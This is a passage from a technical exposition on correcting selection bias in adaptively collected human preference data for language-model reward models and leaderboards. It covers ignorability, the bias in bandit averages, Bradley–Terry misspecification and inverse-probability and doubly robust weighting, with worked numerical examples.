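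Carelessness and dissent affect answers differently. Carelessness moves a person's choices towards 50%, so it can't explain why the minority picks the formal answer only 20% of the time, although a misread instruction could. Repeating a question also helps tell them apart. If each answer is independent, someone who prefers one option 80% of the time will give the same answer twice 68% of the time, compared with 50% for someone choosing at random. Both checks require several answers from the same person.

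Another option is to ask annotators for their reasons. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* that most work treats disagreement as either all noise or all genuine, and that separating the two is hard. They describe one approach in which annotators explain their labels and a second round of judgments checks whether the explanations are valid. If NVIDIA kept the written justifications for HelpSteer3's discarded scores, those justifications might show whether a −3 was a mistake or a real difference of opinion.

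The rule's early mistakes are hard to correct because it stops collecting the answers that would reveal them. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) found that models with a separate component for each annotator poorly train the components for people who contributed few labels. The harm may also fall on particular groups. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of rationality could correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, and recommend auditing the estimates for bias and placing fairness constraints on who gets asked.

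### The records a reuser needs

A reuser can check for most of this if the publisher kept three kinds of record.

- **Annotator identifiers.** An arbitrary code is enough if it stays the same throughout the dataset. Group membership also helps, and a reuser needs it to reweight the annotators to match a population.
- **Invitations and refusals.** These should be counted for each annotator, with dates.
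- **The assignment rule.** This includes the formula, the annotators available in each round, the β estimates at that point and the comparisons used to produce them.

*A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2021) describes a dataset as a list of triplets of question, annotator and reply. It counts "I have no idea" as a reply, because people decline questions when they are tired, busy or out of their depth. If a publisher deletes these refusals, a reuser can't tell whether someone contributed few judgments because the selection rule rarely chose them or because they often declined. Suppose one person received 12 invitations and accepted them all, while another received 200 and declined 188. Both would appear in the file with 12 judgments, though the second person selected themselves, much as volunteers do.

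If a dataset has annotator identifiers and dates but no invitation log, a reuser can look for people whose share of the judgments fell after they disagreed with the others. Splitting their early answers by subject can show what they disagreed about. If the people who disappeared had agreed with everyone about correctness and differed only about tone, the dataset has probably lost a point of view. This check can't rule out that they left by choice.

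Dates can help establish whose judgments were favoured, even without annotator identifiers. Some rules, like van der Meer and colleagues', start with a random batch because nothing is known about the annotators yet, and that batch can serve as a baseline. In the tone example, formal answers would win 68% of the first batch's tone comparisons and 80% of later ones. The reuser has to compare similar pairs, since the rule for choosing comparisons may also have changed the mix of pairs. A rule like Barnett and colleagues' could produce the opposite trend, with agreement falling as it selected noisier annotators.

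Without identifiers or dates, the judgments reveal very little. A 68% win rate for formal answers could come from 100 people who each pick them 68% of the time, or from the majority and minority in the example. Collecting three judgments per pair would not help tell these cases apart if the annotators for each pair were drawn at random from a large pool, because all three would agree on about 35% of pairs in either case. Annotator identifiers would quickly make the difference clear, because over 25 tone comparisons a member of the minority would pick the formal answer about five times, while someone with a 68% preference would pick it about 17 times.

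## Deciding whether the selection can be ignored

Even when a rule clearly favoured some comparisons, the analysis may not need to correct for it. In the long-answer example, a reward model could still learn the win rate on both topics, although most of the comparisons were medical. Statisticians call selection ignorable when an analysis can leave it out without reaching wrong conclusions. Whether selection is ignorable depends on the rule, the model being fitted and what the publisher released, so it may be ignorable for one reuse of a dataset and not for another.

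### Why the selection rule can drop out

The case for ignoring selection rests on the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under a given set of scores. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model means finding the scores that make this probability highest. When the data are adaptive, each round contributes two factors:

(chance that the rule picked this comparison, given everything so far) × (chance of this judgment, given the scores)

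Suppose that in round 200 the rule had a 0.7 chance of picking A–B, and A won. That round contributes a factor of 0.7 × P(A beats B) to the likelihood. The 0.7 depends only on earlier judgments, which are already in the dataset, so it is the same whatever the true scores are. Multiplying the likelihood by a constant does not change which scores maximize it. The same is true of every other round, so we can remove all the selection probabilities and use the ordinary Bradley–Terry likelihood.

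By this argument, a reuser doesn't need to know the selection probabilities, or even the rule's formula. The argument also holds for deterministic rules, whose factor is always one.

In a 1976 paper on missing data, Donald Rubin set out the general conditions for ignoring the selection. Here the missing data are the judgments that were never collected. The rule for choosing which judgments to collect may depend only on information that the analysis includes, and the fitted model must correctly describe how the judgments arise. Rubin also required that the rule's settings carry no further information about the scores.

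Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) rely on this argument in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, a study of 1.8 million Arena votes. They treat the likelihood as valid because Arena's adaptive sampling depends only on votes already observed. That addresses the first condition, but their results cast doubt on the second.

### Averages based on a few votes

An estimate can be biased even when the selection is ignorable. This can happen when a response's true win rate against a standard opponent is exactly half, but it gets a second vote only if it wins the first.

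| Votes | Chance | Observed win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 50% | 0 |
| Win, then loss | 25% | 0.5 |
| Win, then win | 25% | 1 |

The expected win rate for a single response is 0.125 + 0.25 = 0.375, although the true rate is 0.5. But with 1,000 such responses, about 500 would get one vote and 500 would get two. Those 1,500 votes would include about 750 wins, so the pooled win rate would be about 50%.

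Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, explain both numbers. They prove that an option's expected number of wins equals its true win rate times its expected number of votes, which is why the pooled figure is right. For the average, they show that

bias = −(covariance of the observed win rate and the number of votes) / (expected number of votes)

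In this example the covariance is 0.1875 and the expected number of votes is 1.5, which gives a bias of −0.125.

Pooling works here because all the responses have the same true win rate. If half of them won 80% of the time and half won 20%, the true average would be 50%, but the better responses would get more second votes, so the pooled win rate would be 56%. Averaging the responses' own win rates would give 42%. We could estimate the true average by using only the first vote on each response, because every response was certain to get one.

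This does not contradict the likelihood argument. If a response with true win rate p lost its only vote, the likelihood is 1 − p, regardless of what the rule would have done after a win. The likelihood is highest at p = 0, but a single loss is compatible with almost any other value, so it is a mistake to treat the maximum as a good summary. If true win rates in the pool were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the responses that lost their only vote would average a true win rate of one-third, whether or not the collection was adaptive.

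Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that this downward bias is general, given two assumptions about the selection rule. First, if the rule picks an option, it would also pick that option if its average were higher and all else were equal. Second, if the rule does not pick an option, that option's past results do not affect which of the others it picks. Many algorithms that search for the best option meet both assumptions. The bias arises because an option with a lucky start gets more votes, which bring its average back down, while an option with an unlucky start gets few votes and its average stays low. In their smallest example, two options get one vote each and the third vote goes to the current leader. If both have a true win rate of 50%, both averages are, in expectation, about 6 percentage points too low.

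Observed win rates can also be too high, so a reuser can't safely treat them as conservative. Shin and colleagues show that stopping the collection when an option looks good, or picking out the best-looking option afterwards, biases its average upwards. If a team collects votes on a response whose true win rate is 50% and stops at the first win, the observed win rate is 69% on average. When one algorithm samples, stops and chooses adaptively, the net bias can be upwards or downwards.

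The direction of the bias can also depend on the outcome. Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas (2020), in *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits*, consider a team that tests several prototypes and stops testing each one as soon as its average crosses a threshold. Across all outcomes the averages are too high, but among the prototypes that never cross the threshold they are too low. Anyone who lowered the average of one of these prototypes because the method overestimates overall would be adjusting it in the wrong direction.

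Collecting more votes helps only with the options that receive them. In *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (2019), Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo prove that an option's average converges to its true value if its number of votes keeps growing. A large expected number of votes is not enough, because the rule that selects options might permanently drop one after an unusual first result.

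The size of the bias depends on how close the options are. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (Wang, Chen and Lu, 2026) calculates the bias for a family of algorithms that includes UCB1, which picks the option with the highest average plus a bonus for having few observations. The bias is tiny compared with ordinary sampling error for a clearly inferior option, and even smaller for a single clear winner. It matters most when several options tie for best, because small fluctuations then decide which of them gets the next observation. With three tied options, a one-sided test at the 5% level would wrongly conclude that an option is worse than its true value about 6.8% of the time after 1,000 rounds, and still about 6.6% of the time after 10,000. Two-sided tests are almost unaffected, because the extra errors on one side are offset by fewer errors on the other. These figures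 come from an approximate formula that assumes normally distributed outcomes, so they are only a rough guide for win-or-lose votes.

All these results concern repeated observations of one option, such as a model's votes against a fixed opponent. They do not directly describe Bradley–Terry scores, which also depend on who the opponents were. They also matter little for a reward model trained on ActiveUltraFeedback, which has one comparison per prompt and therefore no averages for single responses. They do apply to ranking a pool of responses by observed win rate when some responses have one vote and others have fifty.

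### When one score per response is not enough

The likelihood argument also assumes that the fitted model is right. If the model is wrong, the mix of comparisons can determine the result, however many judgments there are.

Suppose people prefer A to B 45% of the time, A to C 90% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, any two of these rates determine the third. The rates for A over B and B over C imply that A should beat C 66% of the time, not 90%, so no set of scores can reproduce all three rates. The fitted scores are a compromise, and the pairs with the most comparisons have the most influence on it.

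We can work out when B overtakes A. Training raises a response's score if it wins more often than the scores predict and lowers it if it wins less often. At the best fit, these corrections cancel out for every response, so the sum over its opponents of

(number of comparisons) × (predicted win rate − actual win rate)

is zero. Now suppose that A and B have equal scores. The model gives each of them a 50% chance against the other, and gives both the same chance, s, against C. If there are w comparisons of A with B for every comparison of A with C and every comparison of B with C, then

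for A: w(0.50 − 0.45) + (s − 0.90) = 0

for B: w(0.50 − 0.55) + (s − 0.70) = 0

Adding the two equations gives s = 0.80, and substituting this back gives w = 2. A comes first if the rule compares A with B less than twice as often as it compares each of the other pairs, and B comes first if the ratio is above two.

| Comparisons of A–B for each A–C and each B–C | A beats B | A beats C | B beats C | Ranked first |
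|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual preferences | 45% | 90% | 70% | |
| 1 | 54% | 81% | 79% | A |
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 80% | Tie |
| 4 | 48% | 79% | 81% | B |

Collecting more judgments in the same proportions only brings the fitted model closer to the numbers in its row.

The general threshold is A's win rate against C minus B's, divided by twice the amount by which B's win rate against A exceeds 50%. Here that is 0.20 / 0.10 = 2. If B beat A only 51% of the time, B would rank first only if A and B were compared more than ten times as often as each of the other pairs.

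Ratios above two are easy to reach, since many rules concentrate on close pairs. In the earlier three-model example, the selection probabilities at round 200 were 0.7 for A–B, 0.2 for A–C and 0.1 for B–C. A dataset with those proportions and these preferences would rank B first.

The selection probabilities still drop out of the likelihood in this example. The model fails because it has too few scores to describe the preferences. Estimating a separate win rate for each pair would give 45%, 90% and 70% from any mix, given enough comparisons of each.

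It is also unclear which ranking is correct. B usually beats A when people compare them directly. But A wins more often against an opponent picked at random from the other two, 67.5% of the time compared with 62.5% for B. This second measure is called the Borda count.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda counts when the judgments depend on hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects a judgment but is not an input to the model, such as who the annotator is. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model that can give each response any score, and pairs drawn uniformly at random.

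Disagreement alone could produce the preferences in the example, even if every annotator were perfectly consistent:

| Share of annotators | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | B | A | C |
| 30% | A | C | B |
| 15% | A | B | C |
| 10% | B | C | A |

B is the first choice of 55% of these people but the last choice of 30%, whereas only 10% put A last. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the Borda count tends to favour a compromise like A over a response like B that people either love or hate.

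Their survey also states the theorem for unequal sampling, where the Borda count becomes the chance of beating an opponent drawn from the sampling distribution. If the rule draws both members of each pair independently, picking A and B 40% of the time each and C 20%, it compares A with B twice as often as it compares either with C. Counting a draw against itself as half a win, A's score is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.56. B's score is also 0.56, which is the tie in the table above. Oversampling A and B makes each a more frequent opponent for the other, which gives B's narrow advantage over A more weight.

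This version of the theorem does not cover adaptive rules such as DeltaUCB, which pairs strong responses with weak ones and so doesn't draw the two independently. With many responses, the ranking from such data need not follow any single Borda count.

Bakshi and colleagues tested how well one score per model describes human votes on Arena. They expected votes between near-copies to be unusually decisive, because people would compare such models on the few details in which they differ. To measure this, they gave the Bradley–Terry log-odds a separate multiplier for each kind of related pair. The multiplier was 1.37 for versions of one model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted 70% win rate into 76%. Llama 3 70B, for example, won 64.7% of votes against Llama 3 8B, compared with the 60.3% implied by their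 results against other models. The effect was in the same direction in a smaller release from 2025.

The leaderboard hardly changed when Bakshi and colleagues corrected for this. The old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.9999, no model moved more than three places and no two related models swapped order. They attribute the small change to the mix of votes, about 89% of which were between unrelated models. The Bradley–Terry model's error therefore matters for predicting the result of one matchup but has little effect on Arena's order. That might not hold under a different selection rule. Related models tend to have similar scores, so a rule that favored near-ties could make votes between them a much larger share of the data.

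It is not known whether reward models have the same problem. Two responses from one model to the same prompt are also near-copies. In a dataset of human judgments of summaries, Bakshi and colleagues found a multiplier of 1.17 for such pairs, but the effect was not clear in the training portion alone. If it is real, mixing pairs from one model, like those Oh and colleagues used, with pairs from thirty models would distort the score differences.

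### When the rule used something that is missing

A correct model is not enough either if the selection depended on information that the publisher left out. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso, 2017) gives an example in which people rank three items but the dataset contains only the comparison between each person's top two. The rankings follow a model that agrees exactly with Bradley–Terry, with item strengths in the ratio 14 to 5 to 1. The last column below shows the same calculation for a publisher who instead keeps the comparison between each person's best and worst items.

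| Comparison | True win rate | Only the top two kept | Only the best and worst kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| First item beats second | 74% | 71% | 88% |
| First item beats third | 93% | 76% | 98% |
| Second item beats third | 83% | 56% | 86% |

When the publisher keeps only the top two items, the weakest item appears only if the person liked it unusually well, so it looks much better than it is. When the publisher keeps the extremes, every difference looks larger than it is. In both cases, the same judgment determined which item won and whether the comparison appeared in the data.

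ActiveUltraFeedback's MaxMin method, which pairs the judge's best and worst responses, works like the last column. If all thirty responses to every prompt were equally good and the judge's scores differed only by chance, the dataset would still show a clear winner for each prompt. DRTS and DeltaUCB also favour large gaps, but the judge's scores for a pair cannot affect whether they pick it.

Filtering after collection can do the same damage. In the example with 1,000 responses, suppose the publisher drops every response with fewer than two votes. The remaining 500 all won their first vote, so together they have 750 wins in 1,000 votes, or 75%. If the publisher instead keeps only the latest vote on each response, the win rate is 25%. The complete file had the correct rate of 50%, and nothing in either reduced file would reveal the change.

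This is also a small gap in Bakshi and colleagues' argument. The full Arena log contains the votes on which the sampling depended, but they analysed only pairs with at least 50 non-tied votes, which excludes some of those votes. The effect is probably minor with so many votes per pair. Raising the cutoff to 200 changed the multiplier for versions of one model from 1.37 to 1.44 and barely changed the other two multipliers.

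Removing annotator identifiers can also make selection impossible to ignore. In the tone example, the rule stopped selecting the minority who preferred a casual style. With identifiers, an analyst could fit a model that lets preferences differ between people, and use the minority's early answers to estimate what they would have said later. If the identifiers are removed, the analyst cannot tell that the later answers come from a group with different tastes.

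Some missing information is harmless. Suppose the developers first used private comparisons to train the reward model that guided selection. Given the true scores, other people's judgments of other pairs do not help predict a new annotator's judgment of the selected pair, so the fitted scores will still converge on the right values if the model is correct. A missing input is a problem if it would help predict the judgment beyond what the fitted model already takes into account, as a private ranking of the same responses by the same person would.

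### A dispute over adaptive surveys

Twenty years ago, marketing researchers argued about whether this kind of selection can be ignored. They use conjoint analysis to estimate how much each feature of a product is worth to people. In the adaptive version sold by Sawtooth Software, respondents see two products and say how strongly they prefer one. The program uses their answers to pick the next pair, choosing two products that seem as close as possible in value.

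Hauser and Toubia (2005) showed in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* that this biases the estimates. They simulated 1,000 respondents with identical tastes and unbiased random errors, each answering 20 questions. The average estimate was 11.8 for a feature with a true value of 10, and 111.6 for one with a true value of 100. Because the smaller values rose proportionally more, the estimated willingness to pay for the most valuable feature was $142 instead of $150. If that feature cost $145 to make, a manufacturer relying on the estimate would wrongly leave it out.

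They attribute the bias to a "winner's curse". The pair that looks most evenly matched often looks that way because of errors in earlier answers, so its true gap tends to be larger than predicted. To test this, they kept the questions the program had chosen but generated new random errors for the answers, and the bias disappeared.

Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, replied that the likelihood contains all the information the observed data provide about people's preferences, and that the way the program chose its questions drops out. Bayesian analysis follows this likelihood principle automatically, so they consider the selection ignorable for estimation.

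Hauser and Toubia asked whether an estimate would be right on average if one repeated the survey many times, while Liu, Otter and Allenby asked what to conclude from the survey that actually took place. In the example with one or two votes, the expected win rate of 0.375 relates to the first question and the valid likelihood to the second.

However, Hauser and Toubia's second objection concerns the model. Suppose half the respondents value a handle at $10 and a logo at $30, and the other half the reverse. Everyone answers without error. The first question asks how much more the handle is worth than the logo, and the second asks for the value of whichever seems to be worth less. Half the first answers are −$20 and half are +$20, and all the second answers are $10. If we fit one set of values for everyone, both features come out at $10, although each is worth $20 on average. If we fit each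 person separately, the feature worth less comes out at $10, and adding the $20 difference gives the correct $30 for the other.

In this case an analyst can ignore the selection if they allow tastes to differ and use both answers, but not if they treat the respondents as interchangeable. The error can be large. When Hauser and Toubia simulated respondents with different tastes and fitted one set of values to all of them, the estimates were 41% too low.

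The reply also depends on the analysis including all the data used to choose the questions. Respondents rate each feature before they see any pairs, and the program uses those ratings to choose its questions. But when Hauser and Toubia fitted a Bayesian model to a real survey about laptop bags, they used only the paired comparisons. Because a respondent's ratings help predict their later answers, the likelihood argument would require including the ratings too.

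So Liu, Otter and Allenby are right that the selection can be ignored when an analysis uses the correct model and all the data, and Hauser and Toubia are right that common analyses don't meet those conditions. The biases Hauser and Toubia measured may not be the same size in preference datasets, though, because their respondents gave graded answers. Hauser and Toubia also tested one adaptive method that only asked people to choose, as most preference datasets do, and found no significant bias. But that was a single algorithm, and datasets with graded judgments, such as HelpSteer3, are closer to the surveys that did show a bias.

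### A procedure for deciding

The decision has to be made separately for each reuse.

1. **List what affected which judgments are in the file.** This includes the selection rule's inputs, any filters applied afterwards and the removal of duplicates. For each one that is missing, ask whether it would help predict a judgment beyond what the model already uses. If it would, the selection is not ignorable. The reuser should ask the publisher for the missing information or, failing that, collect a random sample of new judgments to check the conclusion.

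2. **Check what kind of estimate the analysis reports.** Averages for single responses or models are unsafe if earlier results determined how many votes each one received. The reuser can restrict the analysis to votes that were certain to take place, such as the first vote on every response, or fit a model that combines information across responses. Before quoting the win rate of whichever option came first, it is worth collecting fresh votes on it.

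3. **Test the model where the selection was concentrated.** If the data contain repeated comparisons between the same models, compare each pair's direct log-odds with those implied by the two models' results against shared opponents. Bakshi and colleagues found that the direct log-odds rose by 0.99 for each unit of implied log-odds among unrelated models, and by 1.28 among versions of one model. A correct model would give 1 in both cases. For a reward model, compare predicted and actual win rates on held-out comparisons, separately for close and lopsided pairs, for each topic and for each pair of source models.

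4. **Change the mix and refit.** A simple version gives every pair of models the same total weight, however often the rule compared them. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues include this among their ranking methods, using each pair's win rate in place of its number of wins. It is also worth trying a mix that matches the target, such as the topics that users ask about. If the conclusion stays the same, the reuser can reasonably ignore the selection for that purpose, although no reweighting can test pairs that the rule never compared.

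5. **If the conclusion changes, go back to the target.** In the A–B–C example, data with four comparisons of A and B for each of the others would rank B first, and equal weights would rank A first. Someone who wants to know which model does best against a random opponent should use the equal weights. Someone choosing between A and B should look at the direct votes. In simulations based on Arena, Bakshi and colleagues found that about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the win rate between two related models to within 3 percentage points, while estimates from votes against other opponents stayed 2.5 points off however many there were.

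## Correcting for known or estimated selection probabilities

If refitting with a different mix changes the conclusion, the reuser has to decide how much weight to give each comparison. When the selection rule chose comparisons at random with known probabilities, the reuser can use inverse-probability weighting, which weights each judgment in proportion to one over its selection probability. Comparisons of a kind that was rarely selected then count more, to represent similar ones that were not selected.

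### The Horvitz–Thompson estimator

The method comes from survey sampling, where Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the basic formula in 1952. Suppose a pool contains N possible comparisons. Comparison i has the outcome y(i), which is 1 if the long answer would win and 0 if it would lose, and the rule selects it with probability π(i). The estimated win rate across the whole pool is

(1/N) × the sum, over the selected comparisons, of y(i) / π(i)

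In the long-answer example, suppose the pool contains 10,000 user prompts, 2,000 medical and 8,000 about recipes. The rule selected 800 of the medical prompts, a probability of 0.4, and 200 of the recipe prompts, a probability of 0.025. Each medical judgment therefore represents 2.5 prompts, and each recipe judgment represents 40. The 440 medical wins count as 1,100 and the 180 recipe wins as 7,200, for a total of 8,300 wins out of 10,000, or 83%. Correcting the mix of topics by hand gave the same figure.

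The estimator is unbiased because the selection probability cancels. Each comparison in the pool adds y(i)/π(i) to the sum with probability π(i) and adds nothing otherwise, so its expected contribution is π(i) × y(i)/π(i) = y(i). The expected sum is therefore the true number of wins in the pool. This proof does not assume the Bradley–Terry model or any theory of why some comparisons were more likely to be selected.

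The correction requires that the selection rule could have chosen every candidate. If π(i), the probability of selecting comparison i, is zero, that comparison never enters the sum, and weighting can't correct for its absence. If the rule could not have picked recipes, the expected estimate would have been 1,100 wins out of 10,000, or 11%.

When a rule chooses the annotator as well as the comparison, the selection probability is the comparison's probability multiplied by the annotator's. If a comparison has a 20% chance of selection and goes to an annotator who had a 5% chance of being asked about it, the selection probability is 1% and the weight is 100. These weights make the data represent the pool of annotators that the rule drew from. Making the data represent the public requires a separate adjustment, called post-stratification.

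### Probabilities that change with every vote

In adaptive data, the selection probability depends on the votes so far, so the formula uses π(t), the probability of the choice made in round t given everything before it. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (Guo and Xu, 2025) shows why the cancellation still works. Each choice is made before the new judgment is observed, so the two are independent given the past and the prompt. With the past held fixed, the choice therefore contributes a factor of π(t) × 1/π(t) = 1, leaving the average judgment across prompts, which is the target. The argument assumes that prompts and preferences do not drift during collection.

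In the earlier example, a response with a true win rate of 50% gets one or two votes, and it always gets the second after a win. Now suppose it also has a 20% chance of a second vote after a loss. The weighted average divides the second vote by the probability of collecting it, or counts it as zero if it is missing, then adds the first vote and divides the sum by two.

| Votes | Chance | Ordinary average | Weighted average |
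|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, no second vote | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Loss, then loss | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Loss, then win | 5% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Win, then loss | 25% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Win, then win | 25% | 1 | 1 |
| Expected value | | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The weighted average is right in expectation, but one response in twenty gets an estimated win rate of 250%.

Confidence intervals are harder to justify than the estimate itself. They usually rely on the average of many independent observations following a bell curve, but adaptive votes are not independent, because an early loss changes the weights on later votes. The next weighted term still has the right expected value whatever has happened so far, so the errors form a martingale difference sequence. They are like a player's winnings in a fair game, where changing the stake between rounds can't make the game favourable.

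Under this property, errors from different rounds are uncorrelated, so they still tend to cancel out. Martingale limit theorems then imply that their sum follows a bell curve if no single round dominates the sum and the variances from each round add up to about the same total whenever someone repeats the experiment.

The second condition can easily fail. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with two equally good options. Each has a 50% chance of selection in the first half, and the one with the higher average gets a 90% chance in the second half. Weighting removes the bias in the averages, but the estimates do not follow a bell curve. The variance of a weighted term is proportional to 1/π(t), which averages 1.6 over the experiment for the option that leads at half-time and 6 for the one that trails,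 so the trailing option's standard error is about twice as large. Each option leads in some repetitions of the experiment and trails in others, so its estimates follow a mixture of a narrow distribution and a wide one. Running the experiment for longer does not change this.

### The weighted Bradley–Terry fit

The weighted Bradley–Terry fit divides each vote by its selection probability before balancing actual results against predicted ones. For every model, it finds scores that make the sum over its votes of

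(1/π(t)) × (actual result − predicted win probability)

equal to zero, where the actual result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A pair that the rule picks with probability π gets a share π of the votes, each with weight 1/π, so all pairs count equally. To match another target, we multiply each weight by the share that the pair should have. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, start from this equation. Arena's developers proposed similar weights for their leaderboard, and the same weights can multiply the terms in a reward model's training loss.

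In the previous section's example of three models, people prefer A to B 45% of the time, A to C 90% and B to C 70%. If a rule puts 80% of 10,000 votes on A–B and 10% on each of the other pairs, A–B gets eight times as many votes as either other pair. B overtakes A in the unweighted fit once that ratio exceeds two, so the unweighted fit ranks B first. The weighted fit ranks A first, as equal sampling would.

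This correction costs precision. To bring every pair back to a one-third share, each A–B vote gets a weight of (1/3)/0.8 = 0.417 and every other vote gets (1/3)/0.1 = 3.33. If votes are independent and equally noisy, with variance v, the variance of their weighted average is

v × (sum of squared weights) / (sum of weights)²

An unweighted average of n votes has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, a formula due to the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

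effective votes = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Here the weights sum to 8,000 × 0.417 + 2,000 × 3.33 = 10,000, and their squares sum to 8,000 × 0.174 + 2,000 × 11.1 = 23,611. The effective number of votes is 10,000² / 23,611, or about 4,200. If 98% of the votes were on A–B and 1% on each of the other pairs, the effective number would be about 450.

Kish's formula is approximate here because votes on A–C are more predictable than the rest. Allowing for this raises the effective sample size for the average win rate to about 5,000. The loss applies only to questions that involve all three pairs, so an estimate of how often A beats B can still use all 8,000 votes on that pair.

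Weighting is therefore a poor default. When the selection is ignorable, the weights mostly add noise. They are worth the added noise when the model is wrong in a way that matters for the target.

Sargent and colleagues tested a case where the weights do matter. They simulated 10,000 votes on ten models, using a reward model in place of human voters. Their rule picked a pair at random from all 45 with probability 0.1, and otherwise from the pairs within the current top five. Each top-five pair had a 9.2% chance of selection, and every other pair 0.2%. If the top five never changed, the 10,000 votes would be only as informative as about 1,300 evenly sampled ones for a target that counts all pairs equally. The researchers computed 90% confidence intervals for the score difference in every pair and measured coverage, or how often an interval contains the true value over repeated data collection.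 For the worst-covered pair, coverage was 40% without weights and 88% with them.

### Keeping large weights under control

The 250% win rate arose because the formula divides by a fixed number of rounds. Normalised weights divide by the sum of the weights instead, which keeps the estimate between 0 and 1. The response that lost and then won would get (0 × 1 + 1 × 5) / (1 + 5), or 83%. But the normalised estimate is biased in small samples. Its expected value for a single response would be 42%, hardly better than the unweighted 40%. The bias shrinks as the number of votes grows, so it is better to pool many responses before dividing than to normalise each one separately.

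Weighting can remove most of the bias in an estimate without making significance tests reliable. Williams, Nogas and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Statistical Analysis of Data Collected by a Bandit Algorithm*, simulated 5,000 experiments in which Thompson sampling assigned 785 participants to two options. When both options succeeded half the time, the ordinary average for the first option was 2.3 percentage points too low, and normalised weights reduced this bias to 0.3 points. But a test designed to have a 5% false positive rate had a rate of 13.4% without weights and 11.0% with them. When the options differed by ten points, the weighted test detected the difference in 36% of experiments, compared with 56% for the unweighted test. Part of the problem is that the test combined the weighted averages with the ordinary standard error formula, which ignores the variance that weights add.

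Capping the weights is a cruder remedy. It limits the influence of rare comparisons, but it also moves the estimate back towards the mix that the rule collected. In the design with 80% of votes on A–B:

| Largest weight allowed | Total weight of A–B relative to each other pair | Ranked first | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 1.0 | A | 4,200 |
| 2 | 1.7 | A | 5,700 |
| 1.5 | 2.2 | B | 6,800 |
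| All weights equal | 8.0 | B | 10,000 |

A cap of 1.5 looks efficient but gives the wrong answer for a target with equal shares. Reusers who cap weights should therefore report results at several caps. Some papers use "clipping" for a different practice, where the selection rule keeps every selection probability above a minimum during collection, which limits the weights without causing bias.

Doubly robust estimators reduce the variance by adding predictions. For each round, they take a predicted win rate m for the pair of interest and correct it if the rule picked that pair:

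m + (1/π(t)) × (actual result − m)

In rounds where the rule picked another pair, the term is just m. Such estimators are called doubly robust because they converge on the right answer if either the probabilities or the predictions are correct. Hadad and colleagues show that, with known probabilities, the estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, provided the predictions use only earlier data. Good predictions make the estimate more precise. For a pair with a 70% win rate and a 10% selection probability, the variance per round is 6.5 with plain inverse weights and 2.1 with a correct prediction. Normalised weights reduce the variance by about as much in this simple case, but the doubly robust version can reduce it further when its predictions differ from prompt to prompt.

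Sargent and colleagues get such predictions from a language model judge, which also scores 30,000 prompts that no one has voted on. The human votes correct the judge's errors, and the method relies less on the judge for pairs where the judge predicts votes poorly. In the ten-model simulation, the method cut the average squared error of the scores by 36% compared with weighted votes alone, and coverage stayed at 88%. Intervals based only on the judge had a worst-case coverage of zero. Even a good judge cannot replace the votes. Sargent and colleagues prove that if a pair's selection probability shrinks towards zero, no well-behaved estimate of its win rate can keep halving its error each time the number of rounds quadruples, which is the usual rate.

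### Intervals for data from an unstable rule

Hadad and colleagues fix the half-time problem with a second set of weights. A doubly robust term has a variance of roughly v/π(t), so multiplying it by the square root of π(t) makes its variance about v in every round. They then divide the weighted sum by the sum of these weights. Terms from rounds when the option was unlikely to be selected count for less, and the estimate divided by its standard error follows a bell curve even if the selection probabilities never converge. The method requires known probabilities, which can fall towards zero, but only more slowly than 1/t. It also assumes that each option's win rate stays constant.

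In simulations with three options and up to 100,000 rounds, these intervals had roughly the right coverage, even when the weakest option received only about 50 observations. But the ordinary average often had a smaller error, especially when the options differed widely. Someone reusing the data who needs only a single best estimate may do better without weights. The basic method also ignores prompts. *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference* (2021) provides intervals for selection rules that depend on context, but also requires that exploration never stop completely.

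Many selection rules update only between batches, so the selection probabilities are fixed within each batch. *Inference for Batched Bandits* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2020) therefore analyses each batch like an ordinary randomised experiment. Its method estimates the difference between two options in each batch, divides it by its standard error, and combines the results with equal weight. The formula uses counts, so the reuser doesn't need the exact probabilities, but each batch must contain enough observations of both options. With fewer than about 300 observations in total, the method controlled false alarms better than Hadad and colleagues' weights. Above 500, both worked, and Hadad and colleagues' weights detected real differences slightly more often.

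Batch-wise analysis also remains valid under some kinds of drift. For example, if a vendor brings in new annotators who like model C more, the win rates of A and B against C might fall by the same amount. The difference between A and B would then stay the same within every batch, but an average over the whole period would mix the effect of the new annotators with the effect of changes in what the rule selected. Batch-wise analysis would be hard to apply to ActiveUltraFeedback because its batches of 64 comparisons are spread over 435 possible pairs of models.

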